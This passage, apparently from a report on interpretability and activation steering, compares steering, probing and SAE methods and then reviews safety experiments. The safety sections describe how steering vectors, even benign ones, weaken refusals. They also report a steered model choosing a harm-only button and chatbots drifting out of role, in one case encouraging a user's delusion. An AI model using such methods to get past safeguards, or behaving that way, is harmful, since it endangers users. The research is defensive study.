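In the steering test, the models answered ten general instructions per concept at each of 14 strengths. Another language model graded the answers much as in Louapre's Eiffel Tower test, with 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for staying on the topic of the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is again the harmonic mean:

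score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Grades of 1, 2 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. The team picked the best strength for each concept using five of the instructions and reported the scores on the other five.

| Method | What it uses | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction that a language model writes for the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
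| LoReFT | Trained edits to the activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | New values for all the weights | not tested | 0.676 (smaller model and 20 concepts only) |
| LoRA | Small trained additions to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One trained direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | A published dictionary | 0.695 | 0.165 |
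| SAE, feature chosen with the examples | A published dictionary and 144 examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | A simple classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored much higher than the other methods, and its lead was wider on the larger model, where it scored about 1.07 compared with 0.71 on the smaller one. The methods that add a single direction to the activations scored barely higher on the larger model. A prompt is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants a chatbot that keeps mentioning a bridge, since it is free and doesn't require the model's weights.

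Among the vectors, the difference of means beat the labelled SAE feature on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, did much better than either, more than doubling the score. It trains one direction on the 144 examples to both detect the concept and make the sample responses more likely. This requires running gradients back through the language model, which takes more compute than averaging two sets of activations. The comparison didn't include vectors from recursive feature machines.

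A direction that detects a concept well can be very poor at steering. The linear probe came close to the top on detection but scored below 0.1 on steering. Using the examples to pick a better SAE feature for each concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The detection scores also call for some caution, because a program that only counted the words in each text, without using Gemma's internal activations, scored 0.914.

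Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE did poorly at least partly because its feature labels often describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. Every other method learned from, or was prompted with, the written description of the concept, but the SAE relied on somebody having described its feature correctly. If the label mentions study guides and the feature actually represents blog posts, steering with it will produce blog posts, and the judge will give the answer a zero. For the smaller model, Wu and colleagues also steered the chat version with dictionaries trained on the base version, since Google hadn't published any for the chat version.

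### Choosing features by their effect

A feature's label usually comes from the texts that activate it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that these texts are the wrong thing to look at, because many features respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output. They propose an "output score" that tests this effect directly.

To compute it, they first multiply the feature's decoder column by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the feature seems to promote. They then run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the feature turned up very high, and look at the best-placed of those 20 tokens. If it has rank r among the V tokens in the vocabulary, and probability p, they compute

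(1 − r/V) × p

and subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model. A feature that pushes one of its own tokens to the top with a probability of 80% scores about 0.8.

Two of the paper's examples show the difference. A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B activates strongly on the word "primary", as in primary school, but has an output score of almost zero. Steering with it did nothing useful at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated the word "school". A feature for hair in layer 22 has an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength made the model continue a sentence with a coherent description of a girl and her messy hair. Output scores were near zero in the first half of the model and highest in the last third. A user who picks features from early layers will therefore probably be disappointed, even if the labels look good.

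Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the 9-billion-parameter model and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Average steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeated with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.630 | 0.401 |

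The filter's reported two- to threefold improvement holds only against the older published scores. The filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with the paper's own unfiltered run.

The team suggests that the repeat scored so much higher before any filtering because of different instructions or an unstable judge (they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The scores are also calculated differently. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three grades and then averages the results, whereas Arad and colleagues average each grade over the answers first and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer mentions the concept perfectly but is gibberish, with grades of 2, 2 and 0, and another is fluent but ignores the concept, with grades of 0, 2 and 2. The first method gives both answers zero. The second averages the grades to 1, 2 and 1 and gives a score of 1.2, although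 neither answer is good. The second method can never give a lower score than the first, so the claim that filtered SAEs match or beat ReFT-r1 isn't reliable.

The filter also limits the SAE score to concepts whose feature passed, while the published score for ReFT-r1 covers all 500 concepts. In a separate sample of features, even a much looser threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. If the only feature for someone's concept fails the test, the filter saves them the time of trying it, but they still have no feature that works.

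Still, the comparison with their own unfiltered run is fair enough to act on. The output score takes about six seconds per feature on one A40 GPU, so a person choosing among five candidates can check them all in about half a minute. Without a GPU, they can do a rougher version of the test in a browser, because Neuronpedia lists the tokens that each feature promotes.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, focused on the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they checked how well the feature's firing predicted the tag, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per site. Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features gave scores close to LoRA's on several sites, at around 0.6, but prompting still did better.

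They tuned their method on layer 32 and kept layer 17 for testing, which makes the result more convincing. Removing the output score from their selection made little difference, so careful labelling may provide much of the same benefit. But the best 50 matches from a dictionary of 131,000 features are bound to look better than a random sample. When the pair scored 100 random features by their Neuronpedia labels, they got about the same poor result as AxBench. One H100 could process most of the sites within 24 hours each, which would cost up to about $72 per site at $3 an hour. A gaming card could handle some of them.

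*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with rankings. Researchers often choose the features whose activity correlates best with the behaviour they want. Across several methods and tasks, this didn't reliably find the features that steered best. Large dictionaries sometimes split one concept over several features, and the neighbours of a top-ranked feature could work about as well. Goodfire's users had found near-duplicates like these in 2024.

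### Failures on single answers, and side effects

The average score of 0.165 for labelled SAE features in AxBench implies a minimum failure rate, as Louapre's average did. At least 83% of the answers steered by these features failed completely on the concept, the instruction or fluency. The minimum was 76% for the difference of means, 45% for ReFT-r1 and 10% for prompting. AxBench had already picked the best of 14 strengths for each concept before measuring these rates.

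A vector can also push individual answers the wrong way, and AxBench can't detect this. An ordinary answer to a general instruction doesn't mention the concept, so it already gets the lowest concept grade and steering can't lower it. To find reversals, a researcher has to choose a behaviour that the model shows some of the time and compare its answers to each input with and without steering. Suppose that a vector meant to make a model more agreeable raises its chance of agreeing by 20 percentage points on seven questions and lowers it by 10 on the other three. The average gain of 11 points hides the three reversals. Anyone who publishes a steering vector should report the average along with the share of inputs that the vector pushes the wrong way, which can be calculated from the same answers without extra runs.

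Steering harder doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues found that a higher strength lowered the instruction grade for every steering method. In the earlier layers, the concept grade also fell after an initial rise, since an incoherent answer can't express much. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think this makes it better suited to research than to products.

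The published scores probably understate how much steering damages a model's general ability. The instruction grade measures only whether the answer is on topic, so a steered model could get full marks for discussing the right physics problem and getting it wrong. Measuring the damage requires questions with known answers. SAEBench, a later benchmark, includes a test of this kind for removed knowledge. The test suppresses features linked to biology, then counts how many more questions the model gets wrong on hazardous biology and on unrelated subjects. A home experimenter can run a similar test by giving the model 100 exam questions with the steering vector and again without it.

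Some failures come from the recipe rather than the model. Davarmanesh and colleagues raised their success rate from about one in ten fears to three in four by taking the source activations two tokens earlier. AxBench computed its difference of means over every token of the example responses, including many unrelated to the concept. A better choice of tokens might have raised the method's 0.239 score considerably, though nobody has rerun the benchmark that way. The ranking therefore compares particular recipes and doesn't settle how well steering vectors can work.

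### Probes and dictionaries

Interpretability methods that need little compute can also monitor a model without changing it. For example, a company might want an alert when a user's request has a harmful purpose. The obvious tool is a probe. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe has only 4,097 parameters, and a laptop can train it in seconds once the model has produced the activations.

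In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAE features could improve the detection of harmful intent in prompts. On prompts of a different kind from those in the training data, the SAE-based detectors did worse than linear probes, which the team called "really good and cheap". SAEs should have had an advantage on this test, because an ordinary probe can rely on incidental patterns in its training set, such as the length or format of the harmful prompts, while a detector built from a few clean concepts ought to generalize better. Partly because of this result, the team stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs.

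*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reaches much the same conclusion from many more datasets. It tests SAE probes in conditions where they might be expected to help, such as when training data is scarce or labels are wrong. They sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods didn't consistently improve results. SAEs could also reveal bad data and misleading correlations, but simpler methods did so about as well.

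This is because a linear probe can use any direction in the activation, while an SAE-based probe can use only the directions in its dictionary and loses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The restriction helps only if the dictionary's directions are the right ones. The discussion in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* includes the fair objection that the comparison used the same layer for every task. A concept might have a clean feature at some other layer, and picking the wrong layer would hurt a probe limited to a few features more than a probe that can use the whole activation.

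Both results compare SAEs with other tools. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compare SAEs with each other. They trained more than 200 of them, in seven designs, and scored them with eight measures. Earlier work had mostly asked how well an SAE reconstructs activations for a given number of active features. The new measures ask for something closer to what users want:

- One checks how well a single feature can identify a concept that people have labelled in advance.
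- Another, called RAVEL, tries to change one fact and leave its neighbours alone. It might try to make the model believe that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French.
- A third looks for gaps in features. A feature for words beginning with S may fire on 95% of them and miss the rest, because a more specific feature has taken over those words.

The Matryoshka SAE, a recent design, was slightly worse than its rivals at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight measures, and its lead grew with dictionary size. Someone choosing an SAE by reconstruction alone would have passed it over. Karvonen and colleagues also state that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, which they kept so that the benchmark would cover a wide range of criteria.

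Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that two of the eight measures were unreliable. Both delete the features linked to a concept and test whether only that concept disappears. In some settings the scores fell during training, so an untrained SAE would have looked better than a finished one. Rerunning the test on the same SAE with a new random seed also changed the result. In one setting, the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful, and the average score was only 0.094. Chanin, who helped create SAEBench, recommends that people stop using either measure to judge SAEs.

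The other measures performed better, but few of them could separate similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only seven of 34 scores showed a clear difference between the variants, and four of those seven were traditional measures of reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant came first in each of the three training runs. The most dependable measure of concept detection used 113 datasets, compared with five in the original version.

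This is fairly good news for people with little money. Probing scores barely changed with width in Goodfire's low-precision study, which had already suggested that a modest dictionary does about as well as a huge one. If the benchmarks can't distinguish two similar SAEs, there's no reason to pay for the one with the slightly higher score. Good labels and the right layer are likely to matter more than that difference.

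### Finding what nobody was looking for

In December 2025, nine months after its negative results, Google DeepMind's team published Gemma Scope 2, a far larger collection of SAEs than the first Gemma Scope. Google presented it as a tool for safety researchers studying complicated behaviour, such as jailbreaks and hallucinations, in larger models.

The release doesn't contradict those results. The team had found that SAEs were poor at detecting faults that people could already name. A researcher who asks why a model hallucinates hasn't yet identified the cause, so an SAE may still help. It can also be worth releasing the existing kind of SAE for the latest model even if work on inventing a better kind has stalled.

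Benchmarks are good at ranking methods on a fixed task. AxBench clearly ranks methods for making a model bring up a known concept, and the probing studies do the same for detecting one. These tests all use concepts chosen in advance. An SAE can find concepts without being given them, but a test that supplies the labels to every method doesn't measure this ability. AxBench even took its list of concepts from the labels on SAE features, so it relied on SAEs for a good deal of discovery before the scoring started.

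*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* also concedes that the poor probing results matter little to anyone who only wants SAEs for discovery. It adds that the results are still bad news, because people had hoped SAEs would be more widely useful. That standard is fair, since a method that finds the true concepts inside a model should help with practical tasks at least some of the time. If it rarely does, there is some reason to doubt how true the concepts are.

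To test discovery fairly, researchers would hide an unexpected fault in a model, give one group an SAE and another group only the model's inputs and outputs, and count how many people in each group find the fault. This is harder to run than AxBench because it needs human investigators or capable AI agents, and a new realistic fault each time so that investigators don't already know what to look for. The Qwen Team's stray Chinese text doesn't qualify, since anyone reading the answer could see it.

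### Neurons without a dictionary

In *Neural Networks are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire questions whether outsiders need dictionaries at all. He examined Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model whose neurons can take positive or negative values. The two sides of a neuron, called "poles", can respond to different things. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

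Cammarata helped to spread the opposite view. He worked on the 2023 OpenAI project that found few readable neurons in GPT-2. According to Hindustan Times, he has now re-examined that model with current AI tools and judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The 2023 figure was 1.7%, evidently based on a looser cut-off than the one that only one neuron in 300 passed.

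Cammarata's explanation is that researchers gave up too early. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an old image model, fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars, and for years people cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated things together. Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes suppress it. He argues that during training, neurons start responding to things related to what they already detect. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

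That last example also shows a flaw in the claim, or at least an open question, because it is unclear whether a neuron that fires on both "iy" and "do it yourself" has one job. A believable story connects the two, but a clever person with an AI assistant can find one for almost any two things. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look mixed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

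The comparison with 2023 is also weaker than it looks. The 2023 figure came from scored explanations, whereas the new ones count neurons that seem, on inspection, to have one main meaning. Mowshowitz points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like, and it also involves two different models. A random sample of 500 is large enough to estimate the 70% figure to within about four points, but the claim still needs a test that an explanation can't pass just by sounding plausible. Someone could write down each neuron's job, have another person or model predict where the neuron will fire on new texts, including near misses, and publish the scores. Cammarata calls his audit preliminary and has promised a companion paper with technical details.

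Nanda also worries that even correct labels for every individual neuron wouldn't guarantee a complete picture of what the neurons do together, because a model can combine them. Cammarata is more hopeful, and compares the work to a crossword, in which each answer makes the next one easier.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a layer storing more features than it has neurons must have some neurons that serve several features. If nearly all neurons served only one feature, that would be evidence against much superposition in those layers. It would still leave open whether there is superposition in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons.

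The claim matters for access because of a simple fact about how an MLP works. Each neuron i has an activation aᵢ and a fixed vector wᵢ, which is stored in the model's weights, and the layer's output is the sum

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

An SAE's decoder has the same form. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model therefore already has a dictionary for every MLP layer, and can steer with it by using wᵢ as the direction d. Whether that dictionary is any good depends on whether the neurons mean something. The finding by Arora and colleagues that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features gives independent support here, and they used it to build a complete method for tracing a model's circuits from neurons alone. (Two of them, Arora and Wu, also led the work on AxBench.)

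The difference could be large for Qwen3-32B. Neuronpedia lists one SAE release for it, a dictionary of about 65,000 features for a single layer, which Adam Karvonen contributed in May 2026. The site doesn't run the model, so visitors can't test those features or steer with them there. The model has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, about 1.6 million in total, and the download includes all of them.

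The neurons don't come with labels. Describing both poles of every neuron at EleutherAI's old rate would cost about $2,800, and Cammarata's method of looking hard for the unifying idea may well cost more. One laboratory could do this once and publish the results for everyone, but users would still need a GPU with about 80 GB of memory to run the model. Cammarata also can't explain 2% to 4% of the poles, which is between 65,000 and 131,000 of them, enough that some could be important.

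Nobody has published an AxBench score for steering with neurons chosen by their labels. The closest low-budget work is *Do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory project of about 20 hours done as part of an application to a research programme. Its author changed the activations of individual MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B, without an SAE, and found small groups of neurons with a large effect on the output. The effects passed several checks, including a comparison with random neurons. The author was fairly confident that such groups exist, but less sure that a person could interpret them.

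## Safety experiments: what steering weakens and what it protects

Steering can weaken a model's refusal to help with harmful requests, even when the vector was meant to change something unrelated. People may miss this because they are less likely to check behaviour they weren't trying to change. Researchers have also used access to activations for protection, for example to detect false or abusive text and to keep a chatbot from drifting out of character.

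### Harmless goals, more harmful answers

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested two vectors that a well-meaning developer might use. One makes a model less likely to refuse innocent requests, and the other makes it answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The team built both from harmless data and tried them on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, open-weight chatbots with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sent each chatbot, with and without steering, 400 plainly worded harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful and addressed the request.

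Both vectors had the intended effect. With the vector against needless refusals, Gemma, for example, refused only one of 100 harmless prompts, down from 18. The other vector raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. But both vectors also made all three models answer more of the harmful requests. With the vector against needless refusals, Llama 3 answered 154 of them (38.5%), up from 8 (2%). The benefit for Llama 3 was tiny, because it had refused only two of the 100 harmless prompts without steering.

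The JSON result is more surprising, since a text format has no obvious connection to safety. Llama 2 answered none of the harmful requests without steering and 11.5% with the JSON vector.

Xiong and colleagues think the first few words of an answer explain much of this. A model writes one token at a time, and an answer that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse the request. They found that steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens. A JSON answer begins with a bracket, so it can't easily open with an apology.

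They also offer a geometric explanation. Suppose that a model refuses whenever a harmfulness score, w · h, is above 1, where h is the activation and w is a fixed direction. Steering changes the score to

w · (h + αd) = w · h + α(w · d)

If w is (1, 0) and a harmful request produces the activation (1.5, 0), the model refuses. Steering with d = (−0.2, 1) and α = 3 changes the activation to (0.9, 3), so the score drops to 0.9 and the model answers. Although d is nearly perpendicular to w, its small negative component along w is enough to prevent the refusal. In the experiment, each vector moved about 60% of the harmful requests to the harmless side of a similar boundary. The team drew that boundary on a two-dimensional map of the activations, and such maps distort distances, so the 60% is only a rough illustration.

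The main results compare steered models with unsteered ones, so they don't show how a written request for JSON would have affected refusals. Light fine-tuning isn't clearly safer than steering, since training on harmless data also weakened refusals in earlier work that Xiong and colleagues cite. In a preliminary test, the team included harmful prompts in the data used to make the vector, and the steered models kept more of their safety without losing the benefit of steering. The team recommends repeating the safety tests whenever the vector or its strength changes. For a hobbyist, that means generating 800 answers, which seems a reasonable precaution before letting other people use the model.

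Researchers have also used steering to weaken refusals deliberately.

A developer who checks a steered model only with ordinary tests of ability can miss some side effects. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), researchers steered models along a direction they associate with pain, then had them choose between buttons with different consequences. In one version, the steered model 75% of the time chose a button whose only effect was harm. Yet a 32-billion-parameter model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly when steered this way and 137 without steering.

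For comparison, the study also used 140 unsteered conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or gaslit the model. The pain direction was active in these conversations too, but the model chose the harmful button in none of its 560 first choices. Steering therefore produced behaviour that this kind of prompt didn't. The model might also behave this way without steering in rarer circumstances, or it might do so only when someone pushes its activations further than text does. The button was also an extreme option, and a model that never chooses it might still choose a milder harm.

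Since only the vector differs between the two conditions, experiments like these are good evidence that the vector caused the change. They are much weaker evidence of real-world harm. The HarmBench judge doesn't test whether dangerous instructions would work, or whether they contain anything a reader couldn't find with a search engine. The three chatbots in *Steering Externalities* date from 2023 and 2024 and are far less capable than the best models of 2026. Outsiders can't repeat the test on closed models, and according to UC San Diego, Beaglehole's team couldn't try its vectors on them either. But among the models the team could test, newer and larger ones were more steerable, so we shouldn't assume the problem disappears with size.

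### Detectors that read activations

A detector only reads activations, so it can't weaken a refusal. Beaglehole and colleagues used their recursive feature machines (RFMs) for detection as well as steering. At each layer, they measure how far a text's activation lies along the directions the RFM has learned for a concept, and they feed the measurements from all the layers into a small final predictor. With one direction at each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, that predictor takes only 32 numbers as input.

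On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up information in an answer, this method was right 93.8% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o was right 65.2% of the time judging from the text alone, and Llama was right 60.0% of the time when the team asked it directly. So Llama's activations contained a good deal of information about false answers that its own judgments didn't reflect.

The results of the other tests are more mixed. The last three rows report F1, which combines the share of real cases a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

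| Test | What the detector has to find | Best activation-based result | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Made-up information in an answer | 93.8% (Llama 8B) | 65.2% |
| FAVA | At least one hallucination in a text | 68.4% (Llama 8B) | 66.9% |
| HaluEval-Wild | Which of six kinds of risky question a user has asked | 70.2% (Llama 8B) | 46.2% |
| AgentHarm | Harmful requests to an AI agent | 0.850 (Llama 70B) | 0.127 |
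| ToxicChat | Toxic messages | 0.754 (Llama 70B) | 0.544 |
| TruthGen | Untruthful statements | 0.909 (Llama 70B) | 0.899 |

The lead on FAVA is well within the margin of error, and HaluEval-Wild had only 50 test questions. The published table also lists exactly the same accuracy, F1 score and error margins for GPT-4o on a second HaluEval task, so one of the two entries is probably a copying mistake.

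The comparison with GPT-4o also favours the detectors, because they were trained on labelled examples for each task, while GPT-4o had only an instruction. A detector can learn incidental patterns in how a benchmark's false answers were written, which may partly explain the large lead on HaluEval. A model fine-tuned for the same task is a fairer comparison. On ToxicChat, such a model scored 0.772, slightly better than the best activation-based result.

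A newcomer may not need the RFM. The same set-up scored 93.5% on HaluEval with logistic regression instead. The RFM helped more when the team used directions learned from question-and-answer pairs to find hallucinations in more general text, where the best single-layer RFM scored 82.0% and the best single-layer logistic probe scored 71.0%.

In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team built a toxicity detector from SAE features without training a classifier. They ran 2,000 toxic texts and 2,000 clean ones through the model and scored each feature by the share of toxic texts it fired on minus the share of clean ones. A feature that fires on 80% of the toxic texts and 5% of the clean ones would score 0.75. They kept the few highest-scoring features at a layer and labelled a new text toxic if any of them fired anywhere in it.

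In English, this reached an F1 above 0.90 on new texts with both the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Adding more features helped little, which isn't surprising because false alarms add up with a rule like this. If five features each fire wrongly on 2% of clean texts, independently, about 10% of clean texts will trigger at least one.

With a tenth of the labelled examples, the method kept about 99% of its performance, which helps anyone who has to label texts by hand. Features chosen on English texts worked fairly well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. A moderator of an Amharic forum should therefore use Amharic examples to choose features. The team didn't run a linear probe on the same data. Since probes beat SAE-based detectors in Google DeepMind's tests, the main advantage of the Qwen method may be that a moderator can see which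 feature caused a text to be flagged.

A good score on a balanced test can be misleading if toxic messages are rare in practice. A detector that catches 90% of toxic messages and wrongly flags 10% of the rest has an F1 of 0.90 on a test set that is half toxic. If only one message in 100 is toxic, then in 10,000 messages the same detector catches 90 of the 100 toxic ones and raises 990 false alarms.

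One remedy is to have a slower, more accurate classifier check only the flagged messages. In this example it would read 1,080 messages instead of 10,000. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a research round-up, reports that combining probes with classifiers can greatly reduce the cost of monitoring and lower the error rate. The first stage adds almost no computation if the model is already running, since reading one direction at every layer takes about as little arithmetic as steering along it. Google already uses probes to look for misuse in the public versions of Gemini.

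### Steering towards honesty and refusal

In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover tried to steer models away from giving misleading answers. The prompt told the models to hide a problem, so they had to disobey to answer honestly. Without steering, at most 7% of their answers were honest. Steering with a vector against deception raised this to between 77% and 99%, and the text remained coherent.

Glover also tried adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for honesty even if the truth was inconvenient, but this produced honest answers only 1% to 11% of the time. This is the opposite of the Eiffel Tower result, where a written instruction easily beat steering. The results may differ because Glover's request for honesty competed with an explicit order to conceal. Steering may be most useful when instructions conflict in this way.

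This is one person's unreviewed experiment, and he reported the steering strength that worked best. A single added sentence is a fairly weak form of prompting. A model that ignores instructions to withhold information could also cause problems, for example by disclosing one customer's details to another.

Steering a model towards refusing has a more predictable drawback, which is that the model also refuses more harmless prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) measured refusals at several steering strengths, and those of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The directions it tested all behaved almost identically at high strength but still differed at moderate strength, so a developer might find one that stops mostly harmful answers. Finding it requires testing harmless prompts as well, since a model that refuses everything gets a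 perfect score on harmful ones.

### Keeping a chatbot in character

A chatbot is a language model trained to play one character, a helpful assistant, although it can play many others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly chatbots stay in that role. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same questions in their ordinary voice and as 275 different characters, such as a reviewer or a ghost. They then subtracted the average activation for the characters from the average for the ordinary answers, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

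Next, the researchers had other AI models play users and hold 100 conversations in each of four areas. The chatbots stayed close to the assistant end of the axis while helping with code or writing. They drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message predicted a chatbot's position much better than it predicted the change from the previous answer. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model in its assistant role, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it out of that role.

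Drift matters because it is associated with worse behaviour. In a separate test, a model was more likely to answer a harmful question if its first answer lay further from the assistant end, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The type of persona also matters, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both lie about equally far from the assistant.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for each activation's position on the axis. They call this activation capping:

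h' = h − v × min(v · h − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum projection onto it. The method works like Neuronpedia's projection cap, but with a lower limit instead of an upper one. If v is (1, 0) and τ is 2, the method changes (1, 4) to (2, 4) and leaves (3, 4) unchanged. The team set τ at about the average projection for normal assistant answers and applied the limit to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

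They tested capping on 1,100 prompts that asked for something harmful and told the model to play a character who would supply it. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so roughly 26% to 36% would still work after a 60% reduction. The team chose the layers and the minimum by comparing results on these same tests, so the figures are probably a little optimistic.

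In one case study, a simulated user became convinced he was uncovering a new kind of AI mind and mentioned that his family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality". When the team replayed his messages with capping, it answered more cautiously and didn't encourage the delusion. In another, a user in distress said they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama's reply endorsed the idea. With capping, it identified the messages as signs of serious emotional distress. These are single conversations, and the user's messages were fixed in advance, so they didn't change in response to the better answers.

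The main results compare capped models only with uncapped ones, not with models given a system prompt telling them to stay in their role, which would be the simplest alternative to capping. Lu and colleagues also note that they tested no frontier models, that they switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning, and that a simulated user may not behave like a person in real distress.

The method may also need adjusting for each language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that minimums calibrated in English don't transfer to other languages. If a language's normal answers lie below the English minimum, the cap will constantly alter them. If they lie far above it, a chatbot can drift a long way before the cap takes effect.

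### Who has to apply the protection

A cap is code that runs alongside the model and isn't part of it. A company that hosts a chatbot can apply one to every conversation, and its users can't switch it off. But someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the cap. The same is true of Glover's honesty vector and every detector described above. These tools can protect people from a chatbot that behaves badly by accident, if its operator chooses to use them, but they can't stop someone from running a private copy without them to get harmful answers.

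Safety training, by contrast, changes the weights, so it is included when someone downloads the model. The Qwen Team also used SAE features to improve it. They looked for safety-related features that none of their existing examples activated, had a language model write new examples from the features' descriptions, and kept only the examples that activated those features. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights. The training data for every version in the table also included the same 50,000 general examples.

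| Safety examples added | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 new without features | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 new from features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

*Qwen-Scope* emphasises that 8,000 examples, half of them written from features, did almost as well as 120,000 existing ones. This is true of accuracy, which weights harmful and harmless prompts equally. But the whole gain over the other two sets of 8,000 comes from fewer needless refusals, and the model trained partly on feature-based examples answered slightly more of the harmful prompts. Accuracy also doesn't rise steadily with the amount of data (40,000 existing examples gave 70.25%, less than 8,000 did), so differences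 of a point or two probably mean little.

Even so, light fine-tuning cut the share of harmful prompts that the model answered from 73% to less than 25%, with or without features. For someone who plans to release a modified model, fine-tuning is a better starting point than a vector, which protects people only if their host applies it. A school or small company that runs a chatbot for others can use both. Lu and colleagues have published their code, so the main obstacle to adding a cap is getting a GPU large enough for the model.

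## Risk arguments and rules: whether easier steering makes misuse likelier

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can steer it away from refusing in private, so free steering tools might lead to more misuse. Policy researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other technology. The marginal risk of steering tools is probably small at present, because anyone with the weights has other easy ways to get past refusals. But nobody seems to have measured it, and the people who argue about it often have different dangers in mind.

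### More people on an unsolved problem

People give these tools away largely for the sake of safety. In his post on opening Neuronpedia's code, Lin calls interpretability an unsolved problem and sees no benefit in assuming that advanced AI will turn out well by itself. He argues that raising the chance of a good outcome by even 0.01% would save many lives in expectation (800,000 if the bad outcome is the death of all 8 billion people). McDougall and colleagues make a more modest case for Gemma Scope 2. They want outsiders to use it to audit AI agents and develop safety measures. They add that the first Gemma Scope has already helped researchers study hallucination, find hidden knowledge in a model, and train safer models.

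Lin's calculation also applies to tools that raise the risk of disaster. A 0.01% increase would mean 800,000 expected deaths, and he doesn't estimate the probability of either effect. He also says his team turned Neuronpedia's steering page, with a few tweaks, into a prototype for red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. He suggests it could cover topics such as deception and violence. Someone who wants to exploit those weaknesses could use the same page, and anyone can run a private copy of the site. The tools could therefore do harm, as most security tools could, but this doesn't tell us whether they do more harm than good.

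### Whether to publish interpretability findings

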